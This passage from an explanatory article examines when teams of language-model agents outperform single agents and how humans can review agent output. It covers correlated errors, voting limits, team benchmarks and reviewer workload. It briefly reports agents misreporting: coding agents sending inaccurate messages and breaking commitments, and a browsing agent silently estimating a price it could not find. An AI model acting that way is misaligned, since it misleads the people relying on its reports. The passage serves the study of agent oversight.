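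A perfect checker, which could pick out any correct answer, would reverse the order. It would find correct answers to three questions in the first case, where every agent gets the same question wrong, and to all four in the second.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models and measures β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. A method that chooses among the models' answers can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions, so it can beat the best model by at most that model's error rate minus β. If the best model gets 8% of questions wrong, and 5% of questions are ones that every model gets wrong, perfect selection gains three percentage points.

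On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, β was 5.2%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, each of the 130 questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models with complete results. This is partly because the questions are multiple-choice, so some of the 52 models will probably guess right.

### A target of 3.4 errors per million

Even a little sharing matters a great deal when a team is supposed to be almost perfect. The Six Sigma Agent, Lyzr's voting system for business tasks, shows this through its own mathematics. Patel and colleagues model correlated errors as a mixture. In a share r of cases, a common cause makes all the agents right or wrong together, and in the rest they err independently. If one agent is wrong with probability p, and Q is the majority's error rate with independent errors, the team's error rate is:

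(1 − r)Q + rp

If 13 agents are each wrong 5% of the time and err independently, the probability Q that a majority (at least seven) is wrong is about one in a million. If the agents' answers share a common cause in 10% of cases, the majority's error rate is 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about one in 200. Almost all of that comes from the second term, rp, which doesn't depend on the number of agents, so adding agents would barely reduce it.

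Patel and colleagues nevertheless state that 11 agents could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 and still meet the target of 3.4 errors per million. Their own formula gives an error rate of about 4.95% at that correlation, hardly better than one agent. They rearranged the formula incorrectly, so their expression for the largest tolerable correlation gives the smallest share of cases that must be independent.

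Thirteen agents can meet the target only if the correlation between their errors is at most about 0.00005, which means a common cause in about one case in 20,000. Eleven agents would miss the target even if their errors were independent, because they would make about 5.8 errors per million cases.

Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families. By the mixture formula, 13 such agents would be wrong about once in 250 cases, more than 1,000 times the target rate. According to the paper's appendix, its error rates follow from the formula for independent errors, so the 3.4 per million was calculated rather than measured. The company would need nearly 900,000 consecutive error-free actions to demonstrate a rate that low by testing.

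The mixture is a pessimistic model because the common cause affects every agent at once. A difficult case might only raise each agent's chance of error from 5% to 20%. A vote of 13 agents would then be wrong on about 0.7% of the difficult cases, which is far above the target but much lower than one agent's 20%.

### Slips scatter and misconceptions repeat

Errors sometimes seem close to independent. In MAKER's two trial runs on the same 10,000 puzzle moves, no error recurred, which rules out a large overlap in errors but not a small one. At about one error per 1,000 replies, each run would contain only about ten errors. Even if each error had a 25% chance of recurring, there would be about a 6% chance that none did. Some mistakes did repeat in the full run, for example on move 10,241.

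The puzzle made errors more likely to differ between runs because the agents had nothing to plan or look up. Most mistakes were slips in carrying out a known procedure, and a slip in one run needn't recur in the next. But a model that has learned something false, or lacks a fact, is likely to make the same mistake every time.

In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) compared the two kinds of task using teams of up to 30 copies of the same model. They tested 13 small open models and had most of them answer before explaining. On mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, voting by 30 copies changed these models' accuracy by no more than about one percentage point. The copies nearly agreed on an answer before the vote, so voting only confirmed the most common one.

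Two of the models reasoned before answering, and voting improved their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points. The average correlation between copies was 0.66 for these two and 0.81 for the rest. One likely reason for the lower correlation is that separate attempts at a long calculation go wrong in different places. In Kohli's panel of different models, however, reasoning raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46, possibly because it led them to the same plausible error.

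Adding randomness doesn't help the way reasoning does. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised Qwen2.5-7B's temperature, its copies agreed less, but their vote was no more accurate because the extra variety was in the wrong answers.

On Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, about 87% of the squared error came from a bias that all copies of a model shared on a given question. Combining even an unlimited number of copies could therefore remove only about 13% of the error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found almost no correlation between two copies' errors once the model's average error on each question was subtracted, so the shared error came from the question itself.

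When a judgment has only two possible answers, agents that get it wrong all give the same wrong answer. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), models approved or rejected claims, mathematical solutions and programs. The median estimated error correlation between repeated runs of one model was 1.00, and a vote of three runs was barely better than a single run.

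Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes when they share a bias. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily recommendations by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American stocks. When all three gave a recommendation on the same stock, they all recommended buying it more than 95% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to only 1.03 independent voters. The data come from one investor's record over nine months.

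### Different models, information and checks

Using different models to avoid shared mistakes often helps less than people expect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs of models on the same claims, mainly using classifiers trained on the models' internal activity. Choosing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

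By the formula for shared errors, making models more accurate can prevent more shared mistakes than making them more varied. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the share that both accept is about 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that share to about 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate at the original correlation lowers it to about 4.2%. Replacing a good model with a worse one from another family can therefore increase the number of shared mistakes.

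Mixing models helped on the Fermi problems. Five models from different developers had 26% less error as a group than their average member, and did better than the best one alone, because some overestimated where others underestimated. On questions with definite answers, Fortuna and Bertalanič's best mixed team scored 83.2%, below the 86.8% its strongest member scored alone. They also report that in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) only mixed teams avoided hard limits on the benefit of adding agents. Mixing seems most useful when the members are about equally good and have different biases.

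Giving models new information can remove errors that combining different models would not. Two of the hardest Colombian questions depended on a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and another concerned a 2024 court ruling that may have come too late for the models' training. The models had no web access, so adding a sixteenth would not have supplied the missing documents, but giving one model the text might have been enough. However, agents that all read the same outdated file could still make the same mistake.

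A checker is most useful when its errors have different causes from the agent's. Suppose an agent is wrong on 10% of tasks and a checker misses 10% of mistakes. If the checker is equally likely to miss any mistake, 1% of tasks end with an undetected error. If half of the agent's mistakes come from a misconception that the checker shares, and the checker misses all of those and 10% of the rest, 5.5% of tasks do. A program that runs the agent's code doesn't have a language model's misconceptions, but whoever wrote the tests may have misunderstood the specification in the same way.

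Gorbett and colleagues also detect some shared errors without an answer key. They ask two models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. On three harder sets of claims, between 8% and 37% of what the models jointly accepted was false, but the test could prove only 2% to 11% false. The test misses a shared mistake when both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, because their answers are consistent.

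## When adding agents helps and when it hurts

Even an agent that catches other agents' mistakes adds work, because it needs instructions and other agents have to read its reports. Information can also get lost between agents. Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT compared a single agent with four kinds of team to measure when the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. The April 2026 version of their study covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team in the main comparison had three working agents, plus an orchestrator in some arrangements.

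### Six kinds of work

The table gives average success rates, with the change relative to a single agent in brackets.

| Benchmark | Work | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 32% | Decentralised, 35% (+9%) | Independent, 21% (−35%) |
| Terminal-Bench | Running a computer by typed commands | 34% | Independent, 35% (+2%) | Centralised, 28% (−19%) |
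| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 35% | Centralised, 63% (+81%) | Independent, 55% (+57%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 52% | Hybrid, 51% (−2%) | Independent, 44% (−15%) |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | Hybrid, 35% (−39%) | Independent, 17% (−70%) |
| Workbench | Office tasks such as email and scheduling | 63% | Decentralised, 66% (+6%) | Independent, 56% (−11%) |

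The finance questions divide easily. One agent can read a company's official filings while another follows the news and a third looks at the effect on the company's operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent working through the same sources one at a time tended to cover too few of them.

PlanCraft tasks can't be usefully divided among agents. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the crafting needed its own agent, because looking up the recipe takes one instant search and every agent can see the inventory. Averaged over all the benchmarks and kinds of team, using a team lowered the success rate by 0.3%.

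Kim and colleagues say that every arrangement had the same budget, an average of 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. Equal budgets favour a single agent, because a team uses some of its tokens on messages. But other figures in the paper don't fit an equal budget. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the three sub-agents in a centralised team could take 45 between them. Single agents and centralised teams also had almost the same success rate, but single agents had about three times as many successes per token, so the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. In that case the planning losses are worse than they look, and the extra tokens may explain part of the gain on finance. The study doesn't show how well a single agent would have answered the finance questions with three times the tokens.

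### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to all their results. One part of it describes how the effect of extra agents depends on P, the score of a single agent on the same work. With each quantity measured in standard deviations from its average, the effect is proportional to:

0.040 − 0.236P

The predicted effect of adding agents is zero when P is 0.17, slightly above average, which the paper converts to an accuracy of about 45%. Above that point, the equation predicts that more agents will make the result worse. Part of the reason is that a team can't improve on tasks that one agent already gets right, but it can get them wrong. Even a perfect team couldn't improve by 81% on an agent that scores above 55%.

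The results for individual models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench mostly fit the threshold. In all nine cases where a single agent scored below 45%, at least one of the four teams beat it. In the seven cases at 45% or above, this happened only once, when a GPT-5 team scored 70% and the single agent scored 65%. But each score comes from only 20 tasks, and each of the four teams has a chance to beat a low score by luck. A lucky run also makes a single agent more likely to score above the threshold and harder for the teams to beat.

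The exact 45% figure deserves little weight. Teams made almost no difference on average, so any downward-sloping line fitted to the results would cross zero benefit near the average single-agent score, which was also about 45%. Benchmarks with more divisible work would probably have given a higher threshold. Some results in the table also don't fit the threshold. A decentralised team beat a single agent on Workbench, where single agents had their highest scores, and three of the four kinds of team did worse than a single agent on Terminal-Bench, where single agents scored only 34%.

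The statistical support is also weaker than the paper suggests. The six benchmarks cover only six kinds of work, and testing more models on them doesn't change that. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value for the term behind the threshold rose from 0.004 to 0.105, too high to rule out chance by the usual standard. They still call the threshold their most robust finding, but the result they cite shows only that success rates are higher on work that a single agent does well. A related term did pass the stricter test, and it suggests that the arrangements with the most error amplification, a measure explained below, lose more on work where single agents are strong.

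The 45% threshold concerns how much a team adds to what one agent can do, and good teams still need good agents. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 nano solved 5% of the tasks alone and 35% in a centralised team. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 75% alone to 70% in the same kind of team, which was still twice the GPT-5 nano team's score. Improving an agent therefore improves the team but weakens the case for using a team at all. Since people tend to give better agents harder jobs, the same agent may score well above 45% on last year's work and well below it on this year's.

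### Strong workers or a strong orchestrator

A developer who can't afford a strong model in every role has to decide which roles should get one. Kim and colleagues tested this on BrowseComp-Plus with one strong and one weak model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three teams scored higher with a weak orchestrator and strong sub-agents than with the roles reversed, by 21% to 19% for OpenAI, 42% to 37% for Anthropic and 23% to 18% for Google.

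Strong sub-agents did better each time, but differences of two to five points on 100 questions could be chance. All six mixed teams also scored 1 to 19 points below a centralised team made up entirely of the strong model, although the paper gives conflicting figures for the best of them, the Anthropic team with strong sub-agents. In one set it is one point behind the all-strong team, and in another it is 10 points ahead.

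In web search, the sub-agents do most of the difficult work. The orchestrator may be the weak point instead when it has to keep track of a long calculation, as in the MD5 experiment described earlier.

### Two measures of error

Kim and colleagues define error amplification as the extra work that coordination failures cause, and they estimated it from the records of the runs. It was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures can't be multiples of the number of wrong answers, because single agents already failed 53% of the time on the four benchmarks used, and that rate can't double.

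Only the task-level measure counts failures. It divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's. The paper reports a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3, but the success rates in its table give about 1.18 for independent agents and values within 3% of 1 for the other teams.

Kim and colleagues also found that factual errors rose by 4.6% with independent agents and fell by an average of 22.7% in teams whose members or orchestrator checked the work. Checking was especially good at catching omissions. Single agents left out something they had already established at a rate of 16% to 25%, compared with 8% for centralised teams. Too much communication also caused problems. Hybrid teams had a coordination failure rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

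The meaning of 17.2 is unclear for independent agents, because its definition refers to coordination failures and the paper records none for these agents, which don't coordinate. The trace-level measure also had no detectable effect on success by itself. The 1.18 figure is more useful for estimating how many more tasks will fail without checking.

### Can a formula choose the team?

The equation explains about 37% of the variation in the results that Kim and colleagues left out when fitting it. A simpler version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the other terms add little.

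According to the paper, the equation correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. It did much worse on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which Kim and colleagues tested on BrowseComp-Plus. It predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three, but it was best for none. The best teams scored between 48% and 50%, while the single agents scored 45%, 36% and 34%, so the weakest agents gained most, as the threshold would suggest. These models are also now out of date.

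Some conclusions changed as the study grew. In January 2026, Kim and colleagues summarised an earlier version based on 180 configurations. The current version adds SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where no kind of team gained more than 2% on average. On the original four benchmarks, the extra turns that teams take clearly hurt performance more when a task involved many tools. Across all six benchmarks, that effect was a fifth as large and could have been due to chance. The contrast between finance and planning, which comes from the original four, still holds.

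### How many agents

In Kim and colleagues' data, the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. A single agent needed about 7 turns per task, and their fitted curve predicts 69 for a team of six and 157 for a team of ten. They conclude that on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning in teams of more than three or four. Their test of larger teams is less clear-cut. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while centralised teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less and less from adding agents beyond five.

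In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had up to eight copies of a model discuss exam questions for three rounds. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did worse as teams than alone. Larger models often improved at first as agents were added, then declined. In one test, Qwen2.5-72B's score on abstract algebra was 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. The researchers had padded the conversations to the same length, so longer text alone doesn't explain the decline. But they asked only 17 questions, three times each, so four agents gave just six more correct answers than two. The increase in token use is more certain. Each agent reads everything the others have written, so doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the tokens.

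One teammate may help as much as many. Fortuna and Bertalanič let small models revise their answers to school mathematics problems after reading their teammates' answers. Accuracy rose by 26.5 percentage points with one teammate and 26.6 points with 29 teammates. Most of the models had to answer before explaining, so much of the gain probably came from a second chance to reason through the problem. A single agent with five times the tokens gained 12.4 points.

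Fortuna and Bertalanič also use the psychologist Ivan Steiner's classification of group tasks by how the group combines its members' work. When contributions add up, as in a list of ideas, each new member can help. When one right answer is enough, the group also has to recognise it. With 30 agents, at least one was right on 54% of the mathematics problems, compared with 34% for a single agent, but voting hardly raised accuracy.

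### More agents or more thinking

Instead of adding agents, developers can use the same computing power to let one agent work for longer. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, worked out when each choice is better for yes-or-no questions. They measure an agent's edge, which is how much better it does than a coin toss. If giving one agent x times the computing power multiplies its edge by x^β, and using x times as many agents multiplies the team's edge by x^s, then adding agents is the better use of computing power when s is greater than β.

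For example, suppose agents vote in groups of three, the groups then vote in threes, and so on. If the agents are only slightly better than chance and err independently, each layer multiplies the edge by 1.5 and needs three times as many agents. So s is ln(1.5)/ln(3), or about 0.37, and doubling the number of agents raises the edge by about 29%. The team is worth the money only if doubling one agent's computing power would raise its edge by less than 29%. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.4, about the same as in Kohli's panel of judges, doubling the number of agents raises the edge by only 18%.

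Poor communication can remove the benefit. If agents misread more than one vote in six, each layer reduces the team's advantage over guessing, and a large enough team does no better than a coin toss. Von Neumann found the same limit for his majority organs. Liu and colleagues tested the theory only in simulations built on its assumptions. To use it, a developer would have to measure how much a real agent gains from more computing power and how often agents misunderstand one another.

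### Two companies that disagreed

In June 2025, two companies that build agents gave opposite accounts of teams of agents. Writing for Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, Yan (2025) set out two principles in *Don’t Build Multi-Agents*: agents should share context, and actions carry implicit decisions. For instance, if one agent draws a game's background and another draws its characters, each has to choose a style, and the two styles may not match. In a later session, reported in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan discussed how information gets lost as agents pass it on.

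Anthropic's account of its research system, from the same month, was much more favourable. A team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal research test. The team also used far more tokens, so the improvement reflects both the teamwork and the extra tokens.

The two companies were describing different work. Search agents each bring back information, and one agent can decide what to do with it. Coding agents change the same program, so their decisions have to fit together. *CooperBench* (2026) also supports Cognition's caution about code. It found that coding agents sent vague, badly timed or inaccurate messages, broke their commitments and misjudged what their partners were planning. The Stanford computer scientist Diyi Yang says in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that the best coding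 agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs.

Cognition has since partly changed its position. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that the company now runs teams in which several agents contribute ideas but only one at a time changes the code. He adds that groups of agents writing code in parallel still see little real use. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) lists Cognition's working designs: a separate agent that reviews code, a small model that consults a larger one on hard problems, and a manager that delegates. According to the blog gu-log, the reviewer starts without the coding agent's history and finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. These numbers don't show how many of those bugs the coding agent would have found by checking its own work.

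Anthropic has become more specific about when teams of agents help. According to gu-log's summary, a later Anthropic guide lists three situations: when unrelated material would clutter one agent's context, when parts of the work can run in parallel, and when the parts need specialists. The two companies now agree on much, since reviewing code and searching for information both let one agent keep control of the final product.

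### Teams of up to 80 agents

Larger teams have had mixed results. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described an experiment in which 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. The team, running Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

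That makes the team about three times as productive per token, but the comparison was uneven. The independent agents were limited to each project's core code, while the team could look anywhere and found about half of its flaws elsewhere. In the core code alone, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. They had only 12 flaws in common, and the team missed nine that the independent agents found. Bug-hunting also suits large teams unusually well, because every flaw found is useful and one agent's failure doesn't spoil another's work.

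Building a program together was much harder. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to create a fantasy game. The games were all bad, whether the agents organised themselves, had set roles or took orders from a chief executive agent. The share of proposed code changes accepted into the game fell as the teams grew, most steeply with the older models. Eighty Claude Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980 changes and left most of them unresolved. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicting changes mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted.

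Copies of one model can also get in each other's way by making the same choice. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. When agents had to share a system with limited capacity and couldn't coordinate in any other way, they flooded it with requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Better models seem to help when each agent holds part of the information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire, in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option and facts each known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so dividing the information among four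 agents caused errors even with the best model.

However, *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models and found that the more capable ones were not reliably more cooperative, even though they were told to help their teammates and lost nothing by doing so. A developer who replaces a team's agents with better ones therefore has to test the team again, even if each new agent does better alone.

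## What people need from an agent they work with

Teams of agents often depend on a person to catch errors the agents miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, write that assistants need not be as reliable when someone reviews their output. How much less reliable they can be depends on how well the reviewer catches errors, which in turn depends on how the agent fails.

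A person can work with an agent that fails often if the failures are visible, easy to check and reversible. If one in five of the programs an agent writes won't run, the programmer sees an error message within seconds and asks for another version. An agent that sends one customer in a thousand the wrong refund is far more accurate, but it may do more harm because nothing alerts anyone to the mistake.

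### Choosing which tasks to check

Suppose an agent fails 100 of 1,000 tasks, and a reviewer has time to check 200. She checks the 200 on which the agent reported the lowest confidence. If its confidence is lower on every failure than on every success, she catches all 100 failures. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it succeeded, she catches about 20, as she would by checking tasks at random.

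Discrimination measures where an agent falls between these extremes. The table is based on the assumptions that the agent's confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for successes and one for failures, and that the reviewer recognises every failure she checks.

| Discrimination | Failures caught in 200 checks | Failures left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no information) | 20 | 80 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 70 |
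| 0.7 | 42 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 76 | 24 |
| 1.0 (perfect ranking) | 100 | 0 |

A second agent that failed only 50 tasks, but whose confidence did not help predict which ones, would leave 40 failures after the same review. The first agent fails twice as often, but it would leave fewer than 40 if its discrimination were above about 0.81. So discrimination can matter more than average accuracy, but only when it is fairly high. Many current agents are well below that level, so halving their failures would help the reviewer more.

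People who work with an agent need to know which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Good calibration isn't enough, because a perfectly calibrated agent may report the same confidence on every task. Its users would then know how many failures to expect, but not where they are. An agent that reports 60% on every success and 50% on every failure is badly calibrated, but its users could catch every failure by checking the answers marked 50%. Princeton University's *Key Findings* suggests that discrimination, the ability to separate successes from failures in this way, has improved little because developers don't yet train for it.

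*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human review agents needed to meet a reliability target in an audit of patient records. Sixteen agents answered 750 questions, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. A case went to a human reviewer if the agent's confidence fell below a threshold. Alone, GPT-5.4 was 72.8% accurate and Claude Sonnet 5 was 72.5% accurate. To reach 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones (a discrimination score of 0.68 against 0.60). Across the 16 agents, accuracy and discrimination were almost unrelated.

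An agent also has to use enough different confidence levels for people to set a useful threshold for review. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five, and the only threshold that met the requirement sent every case to review. Qwen-3.7-Plus's confidence best distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but the model needed almost twice as much review as the equally accurate MiniMax-M3 because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target.

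No person reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers were right on 68% of the cases they received, but GPT-5.4 would qualify only if they were right on about 81%.

### How well people review

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, before agents were common. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

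Across all the experiments, combining people and AI helped when people were better than the AI at the task and hurt when they were worse. In one experiment, an AI system identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people managed 55%, and people who saw the AI's answers reached 69%. On photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review will add less as agents become better than their reviewers at the work.

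Showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference, which suggests that printing a confidence score beside an answer is not enough. The result doesn't contradict the calculation above, where confidence determines which tasks a person checks.

Combining separate judgments may work better than having a person approve an AI's answer. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups did best because people and AI systems made different mistakes. A person reviewing an agent, however, sees its finished work before forming their own judgment.

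*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested that situation directly. The researchers gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent to write the code. In two of the six, the code had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Although the researchers warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, participants rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

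In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the required check, so they weren't simply lazy, but they often ran the wrong checks. For example, one program totalled members' bills but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.

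Better displays may not fix this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to use a web-browsing agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed.

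The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. In an earlier round, people often accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers take similar shortcuts by assuming that an agent will do what its plan says.

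### Whether the help is worth the checking

People also misjudge how much time an agent saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers and 246 real tasks, in projects where the developers had worked for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

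The developers knew their projects well, the projects had high standards, and the tools dated from early 2025. In February, METR (2026) reported a larger trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both margins of error included no effect. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those who ran several agents at once had trouble recording their time.

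The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current agents, but the gap between people's estimates of their speed and the measured results is a reason to distrust surveys. In May, METR (2026) reported that the median worker surveyed estimated that AI made them three times as fast. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap, gave the lowest estimates of how much more valuable AI had made their work.

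Output figures avoid that bias but have other problems. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

### Bainbridge's ironies

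In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the same problems in automated factories and aircraft. She argued that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including the hardest cases. Operators have to take over when something is already wrong and they need more skill than usual, but automation has removed the daily practice that maintained their skills. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive up to half an hour early to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who answers an alarm can't prepare this way.

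Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. She concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously", and that the systems that fail least may need the most operator training.

The newer evidence best supports her advice about obvious failures. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study readily noticed defects that made the checks fail, but missed most of the silent ones. The evidence that attention fades is weaker. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

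The evidence partly supports her point about skill. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, while experience with agents made no detectable difference. Reviewing code evidently takes skill at writing it. The study was too short to show whether people lose that skill by delegating. Developers who refuse to work without AI must be getting less practice, but METR's trial didn't test whether they had become worse programmers.

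The same irony about hard cases applies to Chatrath and colleagues' audit, because the reviewer receives the cases on which the agent is least confident. If people also find those cases hard, the 90% assumed for the reviewer is too optimistic.

Bainbridge's argument applies in full to agents whose actions take effect at once, but it applies less where work can wait. A plant operator may have seconds to act, while a programmer can leave a change out of the product until she understands it.

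Reid and colleagues suggest keeping reviewers alert by planting known errors among the outputs and measuring how many they catch. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a machine's failure rate would make operators distrust it, but reviewers who know that some errors are tests may not react that way. Feedback seems to help. The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% after Dissanayake and colleagues showed them how their first three programs had done, although practice may explain part of the gain.

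### One person and many agents

A person can follow what one agent is doing, but when she works with several, she keeps returning to work she hasn't watched. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran agents in parallel, most of whom typically ran three at once. The developers sometimes missed that an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer. A dashboard helped 16 developers complete 63% more small jobs in the same time and supervise about one more agent at peak, but it didn't significantly improve their sense of control or their success in redirecting agents.

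Review time sets a limit on the number of agents. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, treat tasks as a queue for human attention, in which each task takes time to review and may return later as repair work. If we also count the time to fix failures that the reviewer catches, the average task takes this many minutes of her time:

m = cr + aF + bG

She checks a share c of the tasks, at r minutes each. She catches failures in a share a of all tasks and spends F minutes fixing each one. Failures in a share b escape, and each later costs her G minutes. If each agent finishes λ tasks an hour, N agents need Nλm minutes of her time every hour. The queue grows without end unless:

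N < 60 / (λm)

Suppose each agent finishes two tasks an hour, a check takes 5 minutes, a fix takes 30, and a failure that escapes takes 60.

| Failure rate | What the reviewer does | Limit on number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Checks everything, catches every failure | 3.8 |
| 10% | Checks everything, catches 40% of failures | 3.1 |
| 1% | Checks everything, catches every failure | 5.7 |
| 0% | Checks everything | 6.0 |
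| 10% | Checks 20%, with perfect ranking | 7.5 |
| 10% | Checks 20%, at random | 4.7 |

Making the agents ten times as reliable raises the number the supervisor can handle only from 3.8 to 5.7, and she could handle only six even if they never failed. To supervise more, she has to check faster or check less. Perfect ranking lets her safely check less at a 10% failure rate. Random checks raise the limit further, to about 19 agents, if someone else repairs the failures she misses, but 8% of the tasks are then wrong without anyone having noticed yet.

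In practice, a reviewer has to stay well below full capacity. In Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, waiting time is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of her time in use. That factor is 4 when she is busy 80% of the time and 19 at 95%. Bartolucci and Vivo also show that an overloaded reviewer who is trying to minimise total delay will let more work through unchecked and spend less time on what she checks. Hiring may not keep up with the workload. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that where anyone can submit work, as with patent applications, the review load can grow at a compound rate while hiring adds capacity at best linearly.

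### Handing the review to programs

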